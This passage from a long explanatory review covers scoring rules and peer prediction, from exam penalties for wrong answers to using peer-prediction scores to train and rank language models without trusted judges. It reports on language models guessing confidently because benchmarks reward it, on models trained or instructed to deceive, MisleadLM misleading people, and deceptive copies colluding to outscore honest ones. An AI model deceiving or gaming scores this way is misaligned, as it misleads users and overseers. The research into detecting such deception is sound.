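Srinivasan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, honesty is an equilibrium in a contest without randomness if the scorer can compare forecasts with the true probabilities. They have no such proof for WOMAC, which compares forecasts with a reference built from the competitors' own forecasts. A forecaster who knows something the others don't would expect the combined forecast not to reflect that information, and could score better by leaving it out of their own. Output agreement has the same weakness, although in WOMAC the outcomes limit which forecasts get the most weight in the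 reference.

### Tests marked right or wrong

Most exams and most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The total is the sum of these marks, but the mark for each question isn't a proper score, because admitting ignorance never scores higher than guessing. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always gets zero.

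The scorer can change this by deducting $c$ points for each error. If a test taker is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average and leaving the question blank earns zero. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

To set this cutoff at a chosen confidence $t$, the scorer solves $t=c/(1+c)$ for the penalty, which gives

$$c=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

| Answer only if more confident than | Penalty per error |
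|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 1/3 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

With a penalty of 1/3, blind guessing on a four-option question scores zero on average. The marks show only whether the test taker's confidence exceeds $t$.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models state falsehoods confidently partly because tests don't penalize wrong answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Some errors come from the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large amount of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but developers choose and tune models using tests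 that give no credit for that answer.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A leaves the other 40 blank, while model B guesses and gets four of them right. If a test gives 1 point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise, model B wins 64 to 60. If the test also deducts 1 point for each error, model B loses 28 to 60. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few specialised tests for false statements won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing. They want the main tests to deduct points for errors and to state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers.

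Their argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They improved both accuracy and stated confidence by adding a squared-error score for confidence to a right-or-wrong training reward.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, gave the same reason for penalising errors in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It argued that marking without a penalty gives models and their developers a reason to attempt every question. The test's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%.

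The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

The denominator contains every question that the model didn't answer correctly. In the example above, model A has a rate of 0% and model B has a rate of 100%, although only 36% of model B's answers are wrong. The rate counts every wrong answer as a guess, even one that the model had good reason to believe. It excludes lucky guesses.

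| Model and effort setting | Date of figure | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October 2026 | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon, high | October 2026 | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 from its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the September rates aren't strictly comparable with the later ones.

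The ranking of these models depends on the marking scheme. Gemini 4 Carbon has a main score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 48. Together with their hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, while Opus answers about 65% correctly and 17% incorrectly. Opus is ahead when errors carry no penalty, but Carbon overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about half a point per error.

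## Trusted spot checks, and the record with human graders

A teacher who can't mark every essay can usually mark a few. A *spot check* compares a randomly chosen report with a trusted answer, such as a teaching assistant's grade. If students agree to grade by the first letter of the title, their grades will match each other but not the grade of an assistant who has read the essay.

Gao and colleagues compared two ways of using such checks. Both reward agreement with the trusted grade on the essays that the teacher checks. On the rest, one gives a flat reward and the other, a hybrid, bases the reward on peer prediction. They proved that, for every detail-free peer prediction scheme they knew of, the hybrid needs at least as many checks as the flat-reward scheme, even though it uses more information.

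### The minimum checking rate

Suppose the teacher checks each of Ann's grades with probability $p$ and otherwise pays her a flat amount $W$. Reading an essay costs her $c$. On a checked essay she expects $y_h$ if she has read it and reports honestly, and $y_l$ if she gives the best report she can without reading. She reads if

$$p\,y_h+(1-p)W-c\;\ge\;p\,y_l+(1-p)W.$$

The flat amount cancels, which leaves

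$$p\ge\frac{c}{y_h-y_l}.$$

The minimum checking rate is the cost of effort divided by what effort gains on a checked task.

Suppose again that half the essays are good and that students who read them grade 80% correctly. The assistant is always right. The teacher scores checked essays by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with the assistant in Bob's place and penalty essays that Ann hasn't seen. For each checked essay, reading earns Ann 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points on average, and grading by title earns zero. If the effort of reading an essay is equivalent to losing 0.03 points, the teacher has to check one essay in ten.

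An assistant who is right 90% of the time still works, but agrees with Ann on 74% of essays, so her gain falls to 0.24 and the required checking rate rises to 12.5%. A shortcut that predicts quality also raises the rate. If tidy essays are good 60% of the time and untidy ones bad 60% of the time, reporting tidiness earns 0.1 per check, and the teacher has to check 15%. If tidiness predicts quality as well as Ann's reading does, no amount of checking will get her to read.

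Ann's classmates can't affect her payment, so honest work is her best choice whatever they do. Gao and colleagues assume that she applies one rule to all her essays, but the result holds without this assumption if the essays are independent, because her signals on other essays then don't help her predict the assistant's grade for this essay or for one she hasn't seen. Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown had already built a grading system on this principle, and Gao and colleagues report that it worked well over three years of a large class.

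### Why peer prediction raises the rate

Now let the teacher use the same score for unchecked essays, comparing Ann with her classmates. If the whole class grades by title, each student earns 0.5 on an unchecked essay and nothing on a checked one. The teacher can deal with this in two ways:

- She can check so often that Ann would rather read even while everyone else grades by title. Ann then earns 0.3 on checked essays, nothing on the others, and pays 0.03 to read. This requires $0.3p-0.03\ge0.5(1-p)$, or a rate of about 66%.
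- She can leave the title equilibrium in place but make it pay less than honest work. Honest students earn 0.18 on unchecked essays, so this requires $0.3p+0.18(1-p)-0.03\ge0.5(1-p)$, or about 56%.

The hybrid therefore needs a rate of at least 56%, compared with 10% for flat pay. Both calculations have the form

$$p=\frac{c+D}{G+D},$$

where $G$ is the gain from effort on a checked task and $D$ is the advantage of the shortcut on an unchecked one. With flat pay, $D$ is zero. Any positive $D$ raises the rate, as long as a check is worth the effort at all.

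The theorem requires that, when effort is free and there are no checks, reporting the shared feature is an equilibrium that pays every agent at least as much as honesty does. Gao and colleagues verified this for output agreement, correlated agreement and about ten other schemes, assuming that the feature is perfectly shared and splits the batch evenly.

Flat pay with checks makes honesty a dominant strategy, while the hybrid only has to make it the best equilibrium for everyone. If a teacher only needed honesty to be *an* equilibrium, the hybrid would require no checks, because a student who grades by title while the others grade honestly gains nothing.

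Gao and colleagues mention a different combination, by de Alfaro, Polychronopoulos and Shavlovsky, which arranges the students in a tree. Assistants check the students at the top, and students in each lower layer are rewarded for agreeing with the layer above. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, because the checks make the top layer honest, which makes each layer below honest in turn. But students have to know which layer they are in, and the scheme treats the layers differently.

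### Peer prediction as an equivalent checking rate

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reached a much more favourable view of peer prediction. They measure a mechanism by the share of tasks that a scorer with access to the truth would have to check to do equally well. An equivalence of 0.5 means the mechanism is as good as checking half of the answers, and zero means it is no better than paying at random.

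"Equally well" mainly refers to the total payment that keeps agents working at a given level of effort. This depends on how clearly the score responds to effort. If $\mu_s(e)$ is an agent's average score at effort $e$ and $\sigma_s(e)$ its standard deviation, the *sensitivity* is

$$\delta=\frac{\mu_s'(e)}{\sigma_s(e)}.$$

In an example with two workers competing for one prize, halving the sensitivity doubles the prize needed to sustain the same effort, unless the prize is already at the minimum that covers the workers' costs.

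A second measure is *measurement integrity*, which *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) introduced to describe how well agents' rewards reflect the quality of their reports. Xu and colleagues measure it as the correlation between rewards and quality. They proved that, with many agents and normally distributed scores, this correlation rises and falls with sensitivity, so either measure can be used to find the equivalent checking rate. Calculating measurement integrity requires a data set with known answers. To estimate sensitivity, the scorer can add errors to one agent's reports and see how far the score drops.

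The simulation had 50 agents and 500 tasks with four possible answers. Each agent did 50 tasks, and each task went to five agents. The error rates came from a real crowdsourcing job, in which workers making full effort would be right about 75% of the time. Workers making no effort guessed at random, so at effort level 0.6 about 55% of the answers were correct. Each agent's pay depended on how many others it outscored.

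At that effort level, correlated agreement performed as well as spot-checking a little less than 50% of the tasks, and output agreement performed as well as spot-checking more than 60%. The determinant mechanism did poorly because its scores were too noisy. Peer prediction also did worse when effort was low, because a careful worker's score then depended on comparisons with careless workers.

Output agreement came out ahead of correlated agreement, the scheme designed to fix it, even though output agreement gives the maximum score for always saying "yes". Xu and colleagues assumed that agents report whatever they see, so correlated agreement's defences against gaming brought no benefit, and estimating correlations from a limited number of tasks added noise. Correlated agreement's value rose as agents did more tasks, while output agreement's stayed the same. The simulation therefore measures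 how well each score detects effort among honest agents, but provides little evidence about which scores would keep them honest.

### Whether idle agents share a signal

Xu and colleagues trace the contradiction with Gao and colleagues to three assumptions. First, Gao and colleagues add up payments task by task, while the simulation ranks agents in a tournament, which usually gets more effort for the same money. Second, they fix the reward for a checked answer, but a teacher who multiplies it by ten needs a tenth of the checks. Third, they assume that idle agents all see the same thing, such as the title, while in the simulation idle agents guess independently.

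In the essay example, if only the reward for checked essays is multiplied by ten, the teacher must check 1% of essays under flat pay and about 11% under the hybrid, so flat pay still needs fewer checks. A tournament doesn't help the hybrid either, because it divides a fixed sum. A class that grades by title collects as much as a class that reads the essays, with less effort. A student who was the only one to read them would tend to come last.

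If idle students toss coins instead, a class of them earns nothing under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, while honest students earn 0.18 for work that costs 0.03. The hybrid then makes honesty the best equilibrium without any checks. Flat pay still needs 10% checked, so the hybrid now needs fewer checks than flat pay rather than more.

Xu and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues' theorem in effect assumes that peer prediction has an equivalence of zero, so adding peer prediction unsurprisingly doesn't help. But they also call the theorem a potentially very strong critique, because agents often share signals that take little effort to obtain. Their example is people rating a language model's answers, who can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

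### Accurate scores that are easy to game

Grades have to be fair to each student, not just on average. Burrell and Schoenebeck note that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F isn't the same as a B. They tested whether mechanisms could grade students on their peer grading, first in simulated classes of 500 and then on about 10,900 grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

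In the simulation, each student graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Students differed in effort and generosity. The researchers measured grading quality by squared distance from the true grades and compared it with the rewards from each mechanism over 1 to 15 assignments.

The best performer was a simple baseline that averages the four grades for a submission and penalizes each grader for the squared distance from that average. After many assignments, its scores correlated almost perfectly with the true quality of the grading. Most peer prediction schemes did much worse, and often worse than output agreement. The researchers left the determinant mechanism out of the main comparison. With 11 possible grades, it needs at least 22 shared tasks, and without major changes it would have given every student a score of zero.

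They then let one student at a time switch to a dishonest strategy and recorded the change in rank. The baseline was among the easiest schemes to game. One effective strategy was hedging, in which a student reports the midpoint between their own impression and the average grade. If the average is 7 and a submission looks like a 3, the student reports 5.

Graders gain by hedging because an extreme impression is partly error, so the midpoint is often closer to the other graders' average. The midpoint is often closer to the true grade too, so a spot check based on squared error could also reward hedging. Hedging still hurts the teacher, because the average of four hedged grades makes weak work look better than it is and strong work look worse.

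The schemes that best combined accuracy with resistance to gaming used a statistical model of grading that estimated each student's bias and reliability. Under one of them, no tested strategy raised a student's average rank in the simulation. The results on the real grades were similar but noisier. However, the strategies were all simple, and the researchers left coordination on low-effort signals for later work.

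### Trick or Treat

None of this shows how people respond to such payments. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on the question, in which workers on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk played a game about Halloween. A group of children visits a house, which is equally likely to be one of two types. Each child secretly gets one sweet, either M&M's or gummy bears. The chance of getting M&M's is 20% at one type of house and 70% at the other. A clown then asks each child what they got and pays the children according to their answers.

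The payments came from a single-task mechanism by Jurca and Faltings, which makes honesty an equilibrium. In the first version, a player who said "M&M's" got $1.50 if a randomly chosen peer said the same and $0.10 otherwise. A player who said "gummy bears" got $1.20 for a match and $0.30 otherwise. Honest groups would average $0.91 a round, but a group that always said "M&M's" would average $1.50.

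The same three or four players stayed together for 20 rounds, or 30 in the fourth version. They saw a summary of each other's earlier reports but couldn't talk. Each player's bonus was the average payment per round. The researchers inferred the players' strategies from their sequences of reports, and a simpler method of classifying the games gave almost the same results.

| Payment rule | Average if all are honest | Games that settled on an uninformative equilibrium | Games that settled on honesty |
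|---|---|---|---|
| unanimous "M&M's" pays most | $0.91 | about 46% on "M&M's" | 5% or fewer |
| both unanimous answers pay the same | $0.98 | 36% on "gummy bears" | under 4% |
| unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | under 5% on a three-to-one split | none |
| unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | under 2% on "M&M's" | none |

There were just over 100 games under each rule. In the second version neither answer paid more, so players needed some other way to coordinate. Gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets, and players said afterwards that they had noticed this and used it.

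The last two rules removed the attraction of unanimous answers but didn't produce honest groups. Under the third rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to answering at random. The researchers suggest that the rule may have been too complicated for players to settle on a better strategy.

Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, whatever they reported, and two thirds of them reported honestly in every round. Peer prediction made honesty less common, with between 15% and 20% of players honest in every round under the first, third and fourth rules.

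This comparison favours flat pay in one respect, because honest players only had to say which sweet they had and so had no work to avoid. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, also stresses this limit. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggested testing tasks where honest answers take effort, and mixing the groups between rounds so players can't settle into a pattern with the same partners. They tested only a single-task mechanism, which lacks the multi-task penalty for constant answers.

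### Populations that learn

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, simulated what might happen under the multi-task schemes. They modelled a large population in which each person follows one strategy and tends to switch to those that pay better. If a share $x_k$ of the population uses strategy $k$, that share changes at the rate

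$$\dot x_k=x_k\,(U_k-A),$$

where $U_k$ is the strategy's average payment and $A$ the population's. The question is how many starting mixtures lead to everyone being honest.

Suppose every essay grader in a population is either honest or always says "good", and two honest graders match 70% of the time, as in the opening example. Under output agreement, honest graders earn more than the others only if they make up more than 75% of the population, and below that share honesty dies out. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, honest graders earn something whenever they are paired with another honest grader, and those who always say "good" earn nothing, so honesty spreads from any starting share.

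Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes found the same pattern more generally. For yes/no tasks with correlated signals, they found that Dasgupta and Ghosh's score led to honesty from every starting mixture of strategies they considered. The older single-task schemes often led to constant answers, even when most people started out honest. Under Jurca and Faltings's mechanism, populations still moved close to unanimity, even though unanimity was no longer an equilibrium.

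They repeated the test with signal distributions estimated from the 104 online-course questions described earlier, using 100 random starting mixtures for each. Correlated agreement was among the mechanisms that most reliably led to honesty. Another scheme, which compares an answer's frequency on one task with its frequency overall, did as well when each task had very many graders, but much worse when each had three.

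The population could choose only from a short list of strategies, such as giving the same answer every time, merging neighbouring grades and grading one step too high. The list did not include strategies based on shared features, such as the alphabet rule.

### Individual learners

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied two agents who adjust their strategies over a sequence of yes/no tasks. They first considered agents with *no regret*, meaning that in the long run neither would have done noticeably better on average by sticking to one fixed strategy. This is a common standard for a sensible learner, but under every mechanism whose scores depend only on a fixed number of recent rounds, two agents can meet it while submitting reports that ignore their signals.

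Their positive result applies to agents who choose among four strategies: reporting honestly, reversing the signal, always saying "yes" and always saying "no". The agents choose according to how much each strategy would have earned so far. In each round, the scorer gives Ann 1 point if her report matches Bob's current report and deducts 1 point if it matches his previous one.

Under this rule, a constant answer can't build up a lead. If Ann always says "yes", she gains a point when Bob switches to "yes" and loses it when he switches back, so her total stays between −1 and 1. Her totals from answering honestly and from reversing every answer always add up to zero. If Bob is honest and both are right 80% of the time on evenly split tasks, Ann gains an average of 0.18 points a round by being honest. After 100 rounds, that puts her about 18 points ahead of either constant answer, so she has little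 reason to use another strategy.

Feng and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, both agents eventually settle on honesty or both settle on reporting the opposite of their signals. A later revision corrected the proof by adding a condition on how quickly agents stop trying other strategies as the leading strategy's advantage grows. Without that condition, an agent's probability of using the leading strategy still tends to 1, but the agent might never stop occasionally using others.

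The paper's simulations don't confirm the theorem. According to the revision, the code drew signals from a distribution that violated the theorem's assumptions, and the measure of convergence also counted pairs who settled on a constant answer. The theorem covers only two agents and yes/no tasks, and none of the agents' four strategies uses a surface feature.

### Other experiments with people

Some experiments have had better results than *Trick or Treat*. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes cite a 2014 study by Faltings, Pu and Tran, in which simple scoring rules encouraged effort and workers didn't seem to coordinate on uninformative answers. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes suggest that the large number of possible answers made coordination harder. Guessing what others will settle on is easier with two sweets to choose from than with a hundred possible answers.

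Gao, Mao and colleagues describe an anonymous survey in which John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists about questionable research practices. Some of the psychologists were offered an incentive based on the *Bayesian truth serum*, which scores people's answers together with their predictions of how others will answer. More of this group admitted to such practices than in the control group. Like players in a single round of the Halloween game, the psychologists had no chance to learn from each other's answers.

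A 2016 experiment by Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, which Burrell and Schoenebeck discuss, is the closest to the classroom examples. Students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, graded quizzes for extra credit. Those whose credit came from a peer prediction scheme graded more accurately than those under simpler rules for awarding credit. They may have worked harder or reported more honestly what they already saw, but the experiment didn't separate these explanations.

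## Language models scored by each other's answers

A scheme that pays people works only if they respond to the payment. With a language model, the developer can use the score in training, which shifts the model's behaviour towards whatever scores higher. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen use peer prediction both to train models and to rank finished ones. They intend it for questions too hard for any judge the developer could trust.

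### Predicting one model's answer from another's

Each comparison involves three models. The *source* is the one that earns the score, the *target* is another model that answered the same question, and the *expert* is a third model, often a much smaller one. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, before and after reading the source's answer. If $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two answers, the source earns

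$$\log\Pr{}_{\text{expert}}[A_t\mid A_s]-\log\Pr{}_{\text{expert}}[A_t].$$

The participants take turns as source and target, and the scorer adds up the results over all targets and experts. The expert never has to decide which answer is right.

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a 10% chance at first and a 40% chance after reading the source's answer. The source then earns log 4, or 1.39. If its answer had instead lowered the chance to 5%, the source would have lost 0.69. An uninformative answer leaves the chance at 10% and earns zero.

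Real answers are hundreds of words long, so the score adds up small changes over the whole text. Most of that text is reasoning, so the reasoning counts for far more than the conclusion. Similar phrasing could also raise the score. Lu and colleagues rewrote reviews in a standard format to prevent this, but Qiu and colleagues describe only a filter for caveats and gibberish.

Correlated agreement and the determinant mechanism have to count reports across a batch to measure how two agents' answers are linked. This method gets that link from the expert's own knowledge, so the scorer can score each question separately and then average the scores. It needs no minimum number of questions, and the questions don't have to be alike.

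The method needs an expert whose predictions reflect how the models tend to answer. Suppose two models answer evenly split yes/no questions with 80% accuracy and make their mistakes independently. If the expert's predictions account for this, honest answers earn 0.066 on average. If both models always answer "yes" while the expert still predicts as if they were answering honestly, each earns log(0.68/0.50), or 0.31, every time. If the expert instead predicts that they will always answer "yes", the score drops to zero. In the experiments, the expert sees three earlier questions with the models' answers, which gives it some chance to detect the pattern.

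### What the two theorems cover

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share one correct probability distribution over everyone's personal answers. Answering honestly is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher score. As in Kong and Schoenebeck's general method, the average score is the mutual information between two models' answers, which can't be raised by altering an answer.

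"Honest" here means that a model reports its own answer, right or wrong. In theory, the scoring also protects a model that is better informed than its peers. If a model names Maine as the state closest to Africa, an expert with the right probabilities would treat that answer as a sign that the model is well informed, while still expecting most others to say Florida. A very small expert may not have those probabilities.

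The scheme also has a score for experts, which the experiments didn't use. It adds the logarithms of an expert's two probabilities and so rewards honest forecasts. An expert would score highest if every answer were completely predictable, so the proof that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium covers only the participants.

The second theorem lets the models disagree about the probabilities, as long as their beliefs are independent draws from one population. With $n$ participants and $m$ experts, no participant can expect to gain more than $\epsilon$ by lying alone, with probability $1-\delta$, if

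$$\min(m,n)\ge 16\,c\,\log\!\Big(c+|\mathcal A|/\delta\Big),\qquad\text{where } c=(I_0+L_0)/\epsilon.$$

$I_0$ limits how strongly one answer can change the probability of another, $L_0$ limits how far two models' beliefs can differ, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers. The scorer also has to average the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

If $I_0$ and $L_0$ are both 1, the formula gives about 1,470 participants and as many experts for a four-option question with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it gives about 1.6 million of each. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments worked with far fewer, so the theorem doesn't explain why the method works with a handful of models.

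Both equilibrium results concern a single model that deviates while the rest stay honest. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee against collusion.

### Training a deceptive model to be accurate again

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics to law, and used the known answers only to check the results. For the training experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, wrote the answers in these pairs. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters.

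This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge model, even one with 7 billion parameters. But it had little effect on models that hadn't first learned to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show that it makes an honest model more accurate. The experiment also used three honest copies out of four, so a deceptive answer differed from the rest.

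### Why a weaker expert can do better

Qiu and colleagues tested the score as a measurement by giving copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions, then checking how well the scores predicted which instructions each copy had received. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times their size. The peer score still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and in these tests it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

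Their explanation is that a capable expert can work out the answer by itself, so the source's answer barely changes its forecast. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps more and a deceptive one does more damage. In a typical run, the method takes 20 to 80 hours of processor time for the full set of questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

Predicting whether an individual answer is correct proved harder. The appendix reports these correlations between scores and correctness, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

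| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low even for a good score, but the negative ones mean that wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones. This may be because a strong expert already expects the right answer, so the source gains little by giving it. When the researchers compared domain averages, the correlation with accuracy rose to 0.50 overall. It was about 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

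Size alone doesn't determine how well an expert works. In a test with one honest and one deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, 44% when it had 3 billion, and 74% when it had 7 billion.

Bayes' rule makes results with only two participants puzzling. It implies that

$$\log\frac{\Pr[A_t\mid A_s]}{\Pr[A_t]}=\log\frac{\Pr[A_s\mid A_t]}{\Pr[A_s]},$$

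so each answer raises the probability of the other by the same factor. If an expert's probabilities were consistent and the scorer compared each model only with the other, the honest and the deceptive copy would tie on every question. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a well-informed source helps the expert predict a poorly informed target but not the reverse, which can't be true of a consistent expert. The difference has to come from something else, such as inconsistencies in a small model's probabilities or the earlier answers it has seen.

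### When several models deceive

With more participants, the number of deceivers matters. The appendix reports tests with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, of which one, two or three were told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but deceivers scored higher than honest models once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest models usually scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. With that smaller expert, a model that switched from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same lost points on average, however many of the others were deceptive.

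This is a mild form of collusion, because the deceptive copies shared only an instruction to be false but convincing. Models could also collude by agreeing on the same false answer.

Most of the deception in these tests came from instructions or deliberate training. The exception was MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. Smaller experts again did better at distinguishing its answers from an honest model's. This makes it less likely that the method works only on models instructed or deliberately trained to deceive, but MisleadLM is a single model with about 7 billion parameters, and today's frontier models are far more capable.

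### Peer Elicitation Games

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues return to scoring whole batches. A generator model answers questions, and three discriminator models label each answer correct or incorrect. Kong's determinant mechanism scores the discriminators on batches of eight questions. The method then shifts each discriminator's probabilities towards labels that score higher, and repeats this ten times. The generator receives the majority label as feedback.

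The method doesn't change the models' weights. It updates probabilities that the researchers extracted from the models beforehand, so the full update takes less than 20 seconds.

The theory assumes that the questions in a batch are alike, that each discriminator applies one rule to all of them, and that the discriminators' judgments are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy, but Frongillo's example of alternating graders shows that this conclusion fails if a peer can vary its reports in a pattern across the batch.

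They also prove that the discriminators converge to a unique, honest equilibrium. There are other equilibria, such as everyone always answering "correct", so the result can apply only near honesty, where the theory confines the models' strategies. The proof also assumes that the payment is concave there, meaning that its slope doesn't increase on the way to the best strategy. But for a discriminator with one rule, the expected payment is proportional to $(a-b)^2$, as before, which is convex. A discriminator that starts closer to honesty than to reversing its labels would still gain by becoming more honest, but the proof doesn't establish that it converges to honesty.

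The tests covered school science (ARC), general academic knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The discriminators were three models with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Test | Best competing method | Best single discriminator before the game | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC, hard | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
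| MMLU | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

The method beat the best single discriminator on every test. On all except GPQA, this gain was smaller than its gain over the competing methods, which also combined the three models by majority vote. GPQA questions have four options each, and even the best result on them was below the 25% expected from guessing.

On MMLU, the three discriminators started at 62.7%, 42.4% and 46.2% accuracy, and all ended between 68% and 69%. Honestly reporting their original judgments could not have raised their accuracy, so they must have changed their labels. They could do so because the method adjusts each label's probability separately for each question, which is not allowed under the assumption of one rule for all tasks. The experiment therefore shows that pooling three models' judgments can improve them, but not that the payment made any of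 the models more honest.

Accuracy also fell slightly on the harder tests when the batches grew from 4 to 15 questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger batches mix more varied questions, making the assumption that tasks are alike less accurate.

### Mistakes as a shared signal

Chen and colleagues defend the independence assumption by saying that the discriminators run separately. But models that run separately can still make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data, and one discriminator was the same model as the generator. In a sample of eight ARC answers from before the game, all three discriminators accepted the claim that a mouse running from a coyote is an example of learned behaviour, and all three rejected another answer that was correct.

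Neither score distinguishes shared mistakes from shared knowledge. In the earlier example, two models are right 80% of the time on evenly split questions. If their mistakes are independent, they earn 0.032 on four tasks under the determinant mechanism and 0.066 per question under the expert's score. If the correlation between their errors is 0.56, they earn 0.129 and 0.287, although they are no more accurate. Both amounts are more than two models with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes would earn.

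This becomes an incentive problem if a model can choose between a quick impression and a careful answer. Suppose all models have the same quick impression, which is right 80% of the time. Careful answers are right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. For the last column, the expert knows how the models are answering:

| A model reports | Its peer reports | They match | Determinant, four tasks | Expert's score, per question |
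|---|---|---|---|---|
| its careful answer | its careful answer | 82% | 0.102 | 0.222 |
| its careful answer | its quick impression | 74% | 0.058 | 0.120 |
| its quick impression | its careful answer | 74% | 0.058 | 0.120 |
| its quick impression | its quick impression | 100% | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The quick impression is a low-effort signal, like the first letter of an essay's title. Graders have to agree to use the letter, whereas models with the same training data may share an impression without any agreement. A model that worked carefully while its peers reported their quick impressions would lose more than three quarters of its score. Because the impression here is usually right, a developer who saw the scores rise might not notice the lost accuracy.

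### How often models make the same mistakes

The size of this problem depends on how similar models' mistakes are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. On a test taken by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another test, taken by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

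Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would share more wrong answers than if they picked at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by estimating each option's appeal from the answers of all the other models. Across 38 models and ten tests, pairs still shared more wrong answers than this estimate predicts. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the excess was 0.167 for the pairs whose ordinary writing was most alike in structure and 0.086 for the least alike. These figures probably understate the problem for peer prediction, because a mistake that all models make counts as part of the option's appeal.

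Language models also tend to make similar errors when they estimate quantities and forecast events. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between 15 small models' errors in estimating quantities, or about 0.65 when extreme cases count for less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research.

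### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for turning such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is

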